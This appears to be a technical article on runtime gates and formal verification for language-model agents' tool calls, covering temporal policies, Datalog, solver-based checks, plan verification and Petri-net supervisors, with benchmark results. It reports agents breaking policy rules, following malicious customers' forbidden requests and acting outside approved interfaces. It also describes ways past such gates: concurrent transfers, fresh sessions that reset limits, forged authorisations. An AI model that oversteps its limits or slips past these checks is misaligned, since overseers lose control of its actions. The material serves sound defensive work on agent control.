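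The operator *formerly within* corresponds to *once* with a time limit, and *since within* to *since* with a time limit. For example, a rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has the same structure as the one about the second edit. It permits a transfer only if a balance check finished within the last five minutes and no lookup of past transactions has finished since. Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts.

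For each tool, the AWS gateway records a *request* when it authorises a call, a *response* when the tool succeeds, and an *error* when the gateway denies the call or the tool fails. A rule that requires a test should refer to the response, since a request shows only that the agent started the test. The rule should also check the output, because a test program can run successfully and report that the patch is broken.

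A rule based on responses can fail to enforce a spending limit, however. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 limit sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. The first two haven't finished when the gateway checks the third, so a rule that counts only completed transfers would allow it.

| Transfer | Total of requests | Decision | Total of responses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
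| first | $2,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| second | $4,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| third | $6,000 | deny | $0 | allow |

AWS's rule for single-use approvals appears to have the same weakness. It permits a transfer if no transfer has finished since the last approval, so two transfers in quick succession could both use one approval. The gateway handles only one authorisation at a time in each session, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, but it doesn't wait for the first transfer to finish before authorising the second. Counting requested transfers instead of finished ones would prevent this, provided that the rule ignores the current request, as the formula with *previously* does, but an approval would then be used up even if the transfer failed.

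The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can get around a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. Rules that require an earlier approval are safer against this, because a new session contains no approvals, so the gateway denies the call. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions, because the recorded history may not match the new rules.

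AWS limits each policy to three temporal operators and each time window to 24 hours. The long release formula already uses all three operators. Cedar's automated reasoning tools can analyse a set of rules, but they don't support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS created a separate language for temporal policies.

Temporal rules are easy to get wrong. One of the seven examples in AWS's introductory post is meant to stop an agent from trading when its human adviser hasn't interacted with it for 15 minutes. As printed, the rule does the opposite and permits trades unless the adviser has interacted with the agent in that time. Another example is meant to limit the total value of trades but adds up a cost field from price lookups instead. Developers could catch both mistakes by running the policy in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, then comparing the log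 with the decisions they intended.

### Containment and recursive rules

MFOTL can't express some requirements, even when the monitor sees every event. Suppose confidential records must never reach a partner's computers. Records can move along open channels between computers, possibly through several intermediate ones. A formula can describe a route with any fixed number of channels, but Kekatos and colleagues argue that no single MFOTL formula covers routes of every length in networks of every size. Their proof sketch relies on a known result that first-order logic can't express reachability in this general sense. The same limit applies to a rule about files at any depth inside a folder.

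Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the result matters much less in practice for a known network, because a developer can list all the routes. But that list goes out of date if an agent opens a channel during the run. If the number of computers has a known upper limit, a longer formula can avoid this problem by checking the current channels. Kekatos and colleagues instead use one monitor to search the current network for a route, another to check the rules about time, and a third to check the text.

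They tested the combination on nine attacks and nine harmless runs in the medical scenario, and on the same number of each in a military supply scenario. Every attack succeeded without the monitors. The three monitors together stopped every attack and allowed every harmless run, but any one or two of them let a substantial share of the attacks through. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and their text monitor only matches a fixed list of keywords, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the monitors would stop unfamiliar attacks. They also found that three tools could place records without triggering the containment rule, and that a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that required a real one.

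A language with recursion can express containment directly. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language for database queries, in a gate called FORGE. FORGE records events in a graph whose connections show which events may have influenced others, and evaluates the rules over this graph before each action. In Datalog, the rule about the second edit could look like this, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

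```
After(x, y)    :- DependsOn(x, y).
After(x, z)    :- DependsOn(x, y), After(y, z).
Retested(d, e) :- After(d, t), Test(t), After(t, e).
Deny(d)        :- Deploy(d), Edit(e), After(d, e), not Retested(d, e).
```

The second line is recursive, so it follows chains of any length. The last line denies a deployment if an edit came before it with no test in between. Palumbo and colleagues use the same kind of recursion to block an email to an outsider if its causes include both untrusted text and confidential data. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so it matters that Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts. Its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

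On AgentDojo, FORGE stopped about as many attacks as methods that track information flow, and it let agents complete substantially more of their tasks. FORGE appears to be a later version of PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in monitored runs. Compliance must therefore include more than avoiding violations, such as completing the required steps, since it stayed below 100% even without any violations. FORGE's guarantees assume that the gate intercepts every relevant action, that the graph contains every relevant dependency, and that the policy matches what the user wants.

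## Can a call or a whole plan be proved compliant before it runs?

A gate that checks each call only against what has already happened can let an agent begin a procedure that it can't finish correctly. To check several steps ahead, a program needs a description of what each tool requires and changes. Researchers developed such descriptions long before language models, to plan robots' actions and prove programs correct.

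### Preconditions and effects

STRIPS, a planning system from the early 1970s, represents the state of the world as a set of facts, S. Each action a has a set of facts it requires, Pre(a), a set it adds, Add(a), and a set it deletes, Del(a). The action may run if Pre(a) ⊆ S, and the state afterwards is

S′ = (S \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

This resembles the firing rule of a Petri net, except that a fact the action requires remains true unless the action deletes it.

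Suppose a patch in the release example has passed both checks and a human has approved it. The agent then notices a small mistake and plans three more steps: *edit, test, deploy*. Any edit voids the earlier checks and the approval. A checker can carry the state forward through the plan:

| Step | Facts before the step | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. edit | patched, tested, scanned, approved | patched | nothing | tested, scanned, approved |
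| 2. test | patched | patched | tested | nothing |
| 3. deploy | patched, tested | tested, scanned, approved | **fails** | **fails** |

The plan fails at the third step because *scanned* and *approved* are missing. A gate that checks one call at a time would also refuse the deployment, but only after the agent had edited the patch and lost its approval. The plan checker finds the fault before the first step runs, so the agent can add a scan and a new approval to its plan.

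The table assumes that the test passes. In 1969, Tony Hoare introduced the notation {P} C {Q}, which makes such assumptions explicit. It means that if the precondition P holds before program C runs, the *postcondition* Q holds when C finishes. For a tool, P and Q together form a *tool contract*. An accurate contract for the test tool guarantees only that the result is "passed" or "failed". A plan therefore needs a branch for each result, and only the "passed" branch may lead to deployment.

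### Rules about pairs of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, prove compliance one call at a time. Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language with five predicates, which developers can combine with "and", "or" and "not". *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, *Exists* requires at least one call, and *Before*, *After* and *Seq* relate two calls. For example, this rule requires an earlier approval of the same release:

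Before(deploy(release = r₁), True, approve(release = r₂), r₁ == r₂)

"True" means that the rule applies to every deployment. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, where t and t′ are positions in the trace:

∀t: tool(t) = deploy → ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = approve ∧ release(t′) = release(t)

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply. In a retail example, the agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer and the order belongs to that customer.

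Because *Before* relates only two calls, it can't express that no edit came between the test and the deployment. Developers can get around this by including a fingerprint of the patch in both calls, as in the MFOTL rule about approvals.

### One solver query per call

Before a call runs, Agent-C appends it to the trace and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether the trace and the rules can both be true at once. The formula leaves later events open, so Z3 checks whether at least one continuation of the run would comply.

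| Rule | Trace including the proposed step | Can a continuation comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before deploying | edit, deploy | no |
| Close each file after opening it | open | yes, by closing the file |
| Close each file after opening it | open, end of run | no |

The last row shows what happens when the model tries to finish. Agent-C adds an event that marks the end of the run and queries the solver again. If a required call is still outstanding, the run ends with an error status.

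With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing the call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then the arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards that argument and the model writes another.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the state that the rules refer to and queries the solver.
3. If the call complies, it runs. Otherwise Agent-C *backtracks*: it discards the text back to the name of the tool, and the model tries again with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
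4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's input, and the run continues.

In one test, a customer gave an order number and Qwen3-8B immediately tried to open the order. Agent-C rejected the call. The model then identified the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call Agent-C allows, and that every run that ends normally is compliant. The proof requires that the rules not refer to the pending call's result, because the solver must check the call before that result exists.

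Having the language model check its own actions would be simpler but less reliable. In Nguyen's *VerAct*, a language model also proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them. This combination had an 80.1% success rate and no violations in 28,080 runs. When models verified their own actions, performance fell by 41%, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors.

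### Closed models

Backtracking requires the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, which commercial providers don't expose for the whole vocabulary. With a closed model, Agent-C therefore waits for the complete call and, if the solver rejects it, sends the entire input again. The guarantee is the same, but the retries cost more.

Kamath and colleagues measured the difference with Qwen3-8B, which can run either way. Backtracking used up to 40% fewer input tokens and up to 54% fewer output tokens. It also raised the model's completion rate from 36.5% to 42.1% on retail tasks and from 36.7% to 39.3% on airline tasks.

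### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues ran five models from 2025 on the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, three times each. With Agent-C, every model complied with the rules in every run. The table shows compliance without Agent-C and task success with and without it, in percent. A run counts as a success only if it completes the task and breaks no rule.

| Model | Retail: compliance without | Success without | Success with | Airline: compliance without | Success without | Success with |
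|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 | 11.3 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 | 17.5 | 52.8 | 30.7 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Compliance is perfect by design, because the gate enforces the rules that define it. The gains in success are more informative, but the definition of success inflates them. A run counts as a failure if an unguarded agent completes the task but breaks a rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agent would have completed anyway. This may be why Agent-C seems to help while the gate of Sankar and colleagues slightly lowered task completion.

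In the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the combined success rate for the two domains rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, which agrees with the table. The abstract of the 2025 version has higher figures that don't match that version's detailed results.

Kamath and colleagues also tested the Qwen models with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against the written policy. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-32B reached 84% compliance and 37% success with AgentSpec, and 77% compliance and 10% success with DynaGuard. On the airline tasks, however, it succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

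The gate made the largest difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when customers were malicious. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Without a gate, Sonnet followed the rules in only 24% of the retail runs and carried out the harmful request in 29%. GPT-5 followed the rules in 71% and caused harm in 4%. With Agent-C, neither model broke a rule.

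### Verifying a whole plan

Agent-C has no information about what the agent intends to do next. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a complete plan, and a program verifies it before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results decide which step comes next.

One of their examples is a plan to cancel a flight reservation:

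1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is at most 24, cancel the reservation. Otherwise deny the request.

The airline's policy also forbids a cancellation unless the agent has checked that the customer hasn't already flown part of the journey. The plan omits this check.

The verifier carries a state forward as in STRIPS, but the state is a formula that covers every result the contracts allow. Let Σ be everything known when the plan reaches a step. For each call, Σ and the condition for making that call must together imply the tool's precondition. The plan must also never get stuck, so wherever it branches, Σ must imply that at least one branch can be taken. In the example, the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24, so the plan always has a next step.

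Finally, the verifier keeps a log of the calls along each path and checks the policy rules wherever the plan can end. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown segments. The verifier, which uses a proof tool called Dafny, rejects the plan and reports the broken rule, and the language model tries to repair it. Soteria allows eight attempts. If none passes, Soteria uses the plan for which it could verify the most.

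Long plans are hard to get right, so Soteria has a library of verified *sub-plans* for common procedures such as refunds. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and the verifier treats it like a single tool. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed the verifier with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### What Soteria leaves to run time

The agent sees the verified plan as a flowchart but doesn't have to follow it, so Soteria's monitor checks every call against the contracts and rules just before it runs. The monitor uses the recorded trace and doesn't need a solver. If it blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan to find another way forward. After each call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result violates it, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

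He and colleagues also describe a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan. This makes the proof apply directly to the run, but it can block harmless requests. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

Verifying the plan is most useful for rules about later events. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't force the agent to make the read call, but the verifier can reject any plan that omits it.

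### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark with long procedures such as editing documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, a language-model judge called NeMo Guardrails, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks contracts at run time. Soteria had no violations, while no alternative exceeded 93% compliance for any combination of model and benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, with the best of the four alternatives before each arrow and Soteria after it.

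| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Each model attempted each task only once, but He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning attempts instead of eight. Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec in 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in violations was clearer, with none for Soteria and an average of 4.4 per run for AgentSpec.

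Without the guard, Opus already complied in 88% of retail tasks, so preventing violations explains little of its large gain there. The unguarded model often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when.

Verified plans alone did not make the agents compliant. He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks:

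| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: compliance | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the run-time monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

The monitor accounted for most of the improvement in compliance. Verification added only two to six percentage points, presumably because the models departed from their plans.

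### Assumptions behind the proofs

A proof of compliance covers only the formal rules, which may be looser than the policy. The airline's policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Soteria's formula accepts either amount in both cases, so an agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies the formula but violates the policy.

The trace can also differ from what happened. To check that customers have confirmed a change, Agent-C adds a tool that only records the confirmation. The solver can prove that this call came before the change, but not that the customer agreed.

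Soteria's plan verifier also simplifies rules about where a value came from. One such rule requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation. The verifier records which tool produced a value but not which call, so a plan can pass even if it looks up two reservations and refunds the first using the price of the second.

Facts can also change while the agent is working. Suppose the agent checks at 9:50 that the customer hasn't flown yet, the flight leaves at 10:00, and the agent cancels the reservation at 10:05. Soteria's rule only requires an earlier check with the right answer, so the cancellation complies. Agent-C can read the state just before each call, which shortens the time between check and call, but its proofs assume that no other process changes the state. Guarding against such changes requires a model that includes events outside the gate's control.

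New information can also make the rest of a plan useless. In conversations, Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer. This is the main reason it cost four times as much as an unguarded agent on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini ($0.125 per task instead of $0.031). On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria with Opus cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent. A new plan has to start from what the agent has already done. If the agent has cancelled a reservation that the customer now wants to keep, later plans may be unable to restore it.

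Solvers take time and can fail to reach an answer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, including time spent rewriting rejected calls, and 333 seconds without it. No solver can settle every formula in Agent-C's language, because it allows multiplication of whole numbers. Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes per query and rejects the call if it gets no positive answer, so a hard formula can block a correct call but can't let a forbidden one through. Soteria's verifier has ten seconds per step of the plan. If it runs out of time, the agent works with a partially verified plan and relies on the monitor.

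Even a fully compliant agent may be of little use. An agent that never calls a tool satisfies every rule of the form "no deployment without approval". With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in all of its airline runs but completed the task in fewer than half. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without any guard, counting runs with violations. He et al. put part of the goal into the contracts, so that a cancellation sub-plan must end with the reservation cancelled or the request properly denied. But the contract doesn't determine which reservation the customer meant, so an agent that cancels the wrong one of two qualifying reservations satisfies every contract and rule but still fails the task.

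## What does a Petri net add when it decides which calls may run?

Agent-C's proofs leave out changes that other processes make to the state. A Petri net can include outside events, such as a human's rejection or an incident, as transitions that a gate observes but can't block. A program can then compute which calls are safe whatever happens next. Gu and Zhu apply this idea to language-model agents. They support it with proofs and computations on a formal model, and with a simulation in which a script proposed the calls instead of a live language model. Their results establish what the gate allows, but they didn't test how well a real agent works behind it.

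Gu and Zhu call their model an *agentic execution Petri net*. Its marks can carry data. For example, an approval mark can carry the fingerprint of the approved patch, which ties the approval to that patch, as in the MFOTL rule. Each transition is labeled with its action, the agent or person responsible for it, and whether the gate can refuse it.

### Four checks on each call

The gate executes a proposed call only if the call passes four checks:

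1. *Mapping:* the call matches a transition that belongs to this agent. An agent that tries to approve its own release fails here, because *approve* belongs to a human.
2. *Validation:* a separate program accepts the content of the call, for example by looking up the recipient in a list of permitted ones.
3. *Enabling:* the marks that the transition needs are present.
4. *Supervision:* a *supervisor*, computed in advance from the net, permits the transition at the current marking.

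In the release example, if a hidden instruction tells the agent to deploy immediately, the deployment fails the third check. The fourth check covers unsafe actions that the net enables. For instance, the net in Gu and Zhu's release process includes a transition for publishing during a release freeze, which the supervisor always refuses. An attacker can't get past either check with persuasive wording, because both depend only on the transition and the marking.

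The simulation compares this gate with no gate and with a classifier that misses 10% or 30% of injected instructions. The script normally proposes the correct next step, but with 15% probability it proposes a legitimate action two steps early. With no gate or with the classifier, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even when nobody injected anything. The classifier can't prevent these deployments because the requests contain no malicious text for it to detect. With the net, no run had an unauthorised deployment, but that result follows from the third check, so the simulation illustrates it rather than tests it. The script also finished every task behind the gate, after about 1.5 refusals of harmless proposals per run. However, it was certain to continue with the right step after a refusal, whereas a language model might give up.

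### Conditions that a call tests or spends

A transition *tests* a condition if it takes a mark from a place and puts it back, so the condition still holds afterwards. It *spends* the condition if it doesn't return the mark. A deployment might test that no freeze is in force and spend a human's approval.

An approval stored as a flag would cover ten deployments, whereas a spent mark covers one.

This guarantee follows from the *state equation*, which adds up the effects of all the transitions that have fired. Let y(t) be the number of times transition t has fired, and let M₀(approved) be the number of marks in *approved* at the start. Each approval adds one mark and each deployment removes one, so

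M(approved) = M₀(approved) + y(approve) − y(deploy)

The number of marks can't be negative. If the place is empty at the start, then

y(deploy) ≤ y(approve)

Deployments can therefore never outnumber approvals, whatever the order of events or the length of the run. The proof doesn't require listing the reachable markings. If *deploy* only tested for the approval, it would remove one mark and add one back, so y(deploy) would drop out of the equation and nothing would limit the number of deployments.

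No finite automaton can express this rule for an unlimited number of approvals, because it has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Suppose an automaton has k states and receives 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k approvals in separate runs. At least two of these k + 1 runs must end in the same state. Let these two have m and n approvals, with m < n. The automaton has to accept n deployments after n approvals. Since m approvals leave it in the same state, it also accepts n deployments after only m approvals, which breaks the rule.

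Eleven states are enough to count up to ten unused approvals, and a program with an ordinary integer variable needs no limit. But the result does affect monitors that store only truth values. The past-time rule for single-use approvals requires that no deployment has happened since the last approval, so it permits only one deployment after two approvals in a row, whereas a Petri net place with two marks permits two.

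A Petri net adds a single model in which a program can prove how limits on tool calls, such as single-use approvals, interact with the rest of the process. Single-use approvals don't themselves require a net. The gate of Sankar and colleagues accepts each customer confirmation once, and only for the exact action that the customer saw. *AgentCap* (2026) issues signed permissions that each contain a call budget and a set of prerequisites.

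### Monitor places

The place *approved* is an example of a *monitor place*, which enforces a limit on how often transitions fire. The method works for any rule of the form

η₁y(t₁) + η₂y(t₂) + … ≤ β

where the coefficients η are whole numbers and β is a whole number of at least zero. The monitor place starts with β marks. A transition with a positive coefficient takes that many marks each time it fires, and a transition with a negative coefficient adds marks.

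Suppose a company allows at most two unannounced deployments at a time, so the rule is y(deploy) − y(announce) ≤ 2. The monitor place starts with two marks. Each deployment takes one, and each announcement puts one back. After two unannounced deployments, the place is empty and the gate blocks a third. A limit of 50 tool calls works the same way, except that the place starts with 50 marks and no transition returns them.

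If the gate can refuse every transition that takes marks from the monitor place, the place blocks only firings that would break the rule. It doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish. For example, the agent may use all 50 of its calls on searches and have none left for the deployment.

### Events that the gate can't refuse

A monitor place isn't enough if a condition can be invalidated by an event that the gate can't refuse, such as a failed test, a human's decision or a release freeze. Such events are called *uncontrollable*, and the supervisor has to avoid every situation in which they could cause harm.

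Ramadge and Wonham showed in the 1980s how to compute such a supervisor. The modeller lists the forbidden markings and the terminal markings, in which the run is over. The algorithm then works backwards:

1. Start with all reachable markings except the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable event can lead directly to a marking outside the set. Repeat until there are none left.
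3. Remove every marking from which the run can't reach a terminal marking without leaving the set.
4. If the third step removed anything, go back to the second.

Let K be the set of markings that remain. The supervisor permits a call if the resulting marking is in K and refuses it otherwise. If the initial marking is in K, this supervisor is *safe*, because the run never reaches a forbidden marking, and *nonblocking*, because the run can still finish from every marking it reaches. It is also the most permissive supervisor with these two properties. At any marking reachable under another such supervisor, it permits every call the other permits. If the initial marking is not in K, no supervisor has both properties.

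Gu and Zhu apply the algorithm to the release process. In one version of their net, the agent starts a rollout and the deployment service later completes it without any further call. An incident may freeze releases at any time, and the freeze may end later. The forbidden markings are those in which a release went live during a freeze. The agent can abort a rollout that a freeze has caught, but the service may complete it first. The algorithm removes markings in this order:

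| Marking | Why the algorithm removes it |
|---|---|
| The release went live during a freeze | It is forbidden |
| A rollout is running during a freeze | The service may complete the rollout |
| A rollout is running and there is no freeze | An incident may start a freeze |
| A human has approved the release | The gate must refuse every rollout, so the run can't finish |
| The human is still deciding | The human may approve |

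The removals continue back to the initial marking and leave only the six terminal markings. No supervisor can make this process safe and guarantee that it can finish. The fault is in the deployment service, which has no step that the gate can refuse once a rollout has started.

Gu and Zhu fix this by splitting the rollout into two phases. The service first prepares the release, and the agent must then make a separate call to publish it. If an incident happens in between, the gate blocks that call until the freeze ends. The table compares the two designs under different assumptions about what the gate controls.

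| Rollout | Events that the gate can't refuse | Reachable markings | Markings in K | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | Freezes only | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| One phase | Freezes and completion | 30 | 24 | No |
| One phase | Freezes, completion, verdicts on the checks and human decisions | 30 | 6 | No safe, nonblocking supervisor |
| Two phases | The same as in the row above | 32 | 30 | Yes |

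The first row is misleading because it assumes the gate can hold back a rollout that is already running. A modeller who makes this assumption gets a proof of safety for an unsafe system. In the second row, the supervisor avoids unusable approvals by preventing the human from approving anything, which a real gate can't do either.

In the two-phase design, the supervisor refuses only one enabled call, which is publishing during a freeze. A developer could have written that rule by hand, so the computation is more useful for showing that the rule is sufficient with two phases and that no rule is sufficient with one.

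A conventional supervisor can only permit or forbid events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can also force certain events to happen before uncontrollable ones. A gate of this type could make the one-phase rollout safe by aborting it whenever a freeze begins, provided the abort always takes effect before the rollout finishes.

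### What refusals cost

In the original theory, an event that the supervisor forbids doesn't happen. But when a supervisor forbids a language-model agent's call, the agent may propose another, which requires another run of the model. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive supervisor can be an inefficient choice for this reason.

Their example has a start, a goal, a room and a forbidden fault. The agent can go directly from the start to the goal or enter the room, where it can exit to the goal or cause the fault. The room is harmless in itself, but it might represent a web page with an injected instruction that makes the agent repeatedly request a forbidden action.

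Suppose the agent proposes to enter the room with probability a = 0.5 and otherwise goes directly to the goal. In the room, it proposes the fault with probability b = 0.9 and the exit with probability 0.1. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, since the room is safe, and refuses only the fault. The agent's first call always succeeds. If it enters the room, it needs 1/(1 − b) = 10 more calls on average to get out. The expected number of calls is

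1 + a/(1 − b) = 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6

A stricter supervisor also refuses to let the agent enter the room. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes

1/(1 − a) = 1/0.5 = 2

calls on average. Both supervisors are safe, but the more permissive one costs three times as much. The gap has no upper limit. If b rises to 0.99, the permissive supervisor costs 51 calls and the stricter one still costs 2.

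If developers limit the number of calls, the agent may fail instead of running up a large bill. With a limit of ten calls, the agent fails under the permissive supervisor if it enters the room and then proposes the fault nine times. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. Under the stricter supervisor, it fails only if it proposes to enter the room ten times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

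To find the safe supervisor that minimizes an expected total, such as the number of model runs, Gu and Zhu start with the most permissive one and remove calls that give a higher total when allowed than when refused. For model runs, let J(M) be the lowest expected number needed to finish from marking M. The supervisor refuses a call that leads from M to M′ if J(M′) > J(M). In the example, J is 10 in the room and 2 at the start, so the supervisor refuses the call to enter.

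The same calculation can determine the order of two concurrent checks. Suppose the agent in the release process tends to request a deployment as soon as the tests have run, but not after the scan alone. The supervisor can prevent these premature requests by making the scan run first, which takes only one monitor place that *scan* fills and *test* empties. With the probabilities that Gu and Zhu assume, this is worthwhile if the probability of a premature request after the tests is above 43/60, or about 72%. The table shows how many additional refusals per run these requests are expected to cause.

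| When the agent makes premature requests | Most permissive supervisor | Cheapest safe supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| After the tests, with probability 90% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| After the tests, with probability 98% | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| After either check, with probability 90% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the last row, neither order avoids the problem, so the cheapest supervisor leaves the order free.

### Agents that react to refusals

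These overheads depend on the assumption that after a refusal, the agent draws its next proposal from the same probabilities as before. A real model receives the error message as input, so it may try something else, repeat the call every time or abandon the task.

In Sankar and colleagues' τ²-bench runs, when refusals gave no reason, the gate blocked 983 calls by the Qwen models for 620 distinct actions, or about 1.6 attempts per action. When refusals included hints, it blocked 719 calls for 526 actions, or about 1.4 attempts per action. The modelled agent in the room example gets an average of nine refusals per visit. The Qwen models therefore retried blocked actions much less than the modelled agent, but they had no injected instruction pushing them to keep trying.

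Developers also have to estimate the agent's probabilities, and runs without a gate may be a poor guide. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, records of unblocked runs may not be enough to determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness. With a bad estimate, the supervisor calculated to have the lowest cost can have a very high one. In one of Gu and Zhu's calculations, the agent nearly always enters the room and nearly always leaves at once. Wrong estimates lead to a supervisor that keeps the agent out, which costs 100 calls instead of 2. The supervisor remains safe because it only removes calls from the set that the safe supervisor permits.

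Gu and Zhu's cost model also requires the gate to hide which calls it would accept, since an agent with that information would change its proposals. This also improves security, because an attacker can use refusals to learn about protected information. But explaining refusals helps agents finish their work. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested recovery on 100 tasks under attack. Agents safely completed 9 of them without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. A developer may therefore gain more from a helpful refusal than from an optimal order of checks. As a compromise, the gate can show the agent which transitions the net currently enables, and the cost model allows this.

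### From the net to the running system

A proof about a net applies to a company's servers only if the net describes them accurately. Gu and Zhu prove that, under four assumptions, a safe supervisor keeps the running system safe. For each assumption, the table gives a failure that becomes possible without it.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The initial marking describes the system at the start | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
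| Every step in the system matches the step recorded in the net | The gate mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy |
| Every marking that isn't forbidden describes a safe state | The modeller forgot to forbid the markings in which a password has leaked |
| Every consequential action and every outside event goes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line, or an incident freezes releases and the gate never learns of it |

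The proof goes through the run one step at a time. The net and the system match at the start, and each step preserves the match. The supervisor never allows a forbidden marking, so the system is never in an unsafe state. The proof fails if the net and the system differ at even one step.

The part of the fourth assumption about the agent's actions is called *complete mediation*. Developers can enforce it by running the agent in a sandbox and giving its tool credentials only to a trusted program that the gate controls. In several incidents in 2026, agents acted outside the interfaces their developers had approved, so developers can't simply assume that it holds.

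A sandbox can't ensure that outside events get reported to the gate. The gate can easily record tool results because it executes the calls itself. A company can also make human decisions take effect only when someone enters them through the gate. Incidents have to be reported by another source, such as the system that declares freezes. If a reported event is impossible at the current marking, the gate stops admitting calls and alerts a human, but it can't react to unreported events.

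The second assumption also restricts timing. The gate has to process calls and events one at a time, and it may record an event only after it has happened. No outside event may occur between a call taking effect and its transition firing in the net. This also applies to the two-phase rollout. If publishing takes a minute, an incident can start a freeze during that minute, and the original problem returns. The final step therefore has to be nearly instantaneous, or the service that publishes the release has to check for a freeze itself.

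### Calls with unknown outcomes

Timeouts are a common reason the net's state stops matching the system's. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines calls that take effect even though the agent receives an error, a timeout or an incomplete response. If the agent retries such a call, it may perform the action twice. The paper proposes a program that checks whether the intended result already exists and lets the agent retry only if it doesn't.

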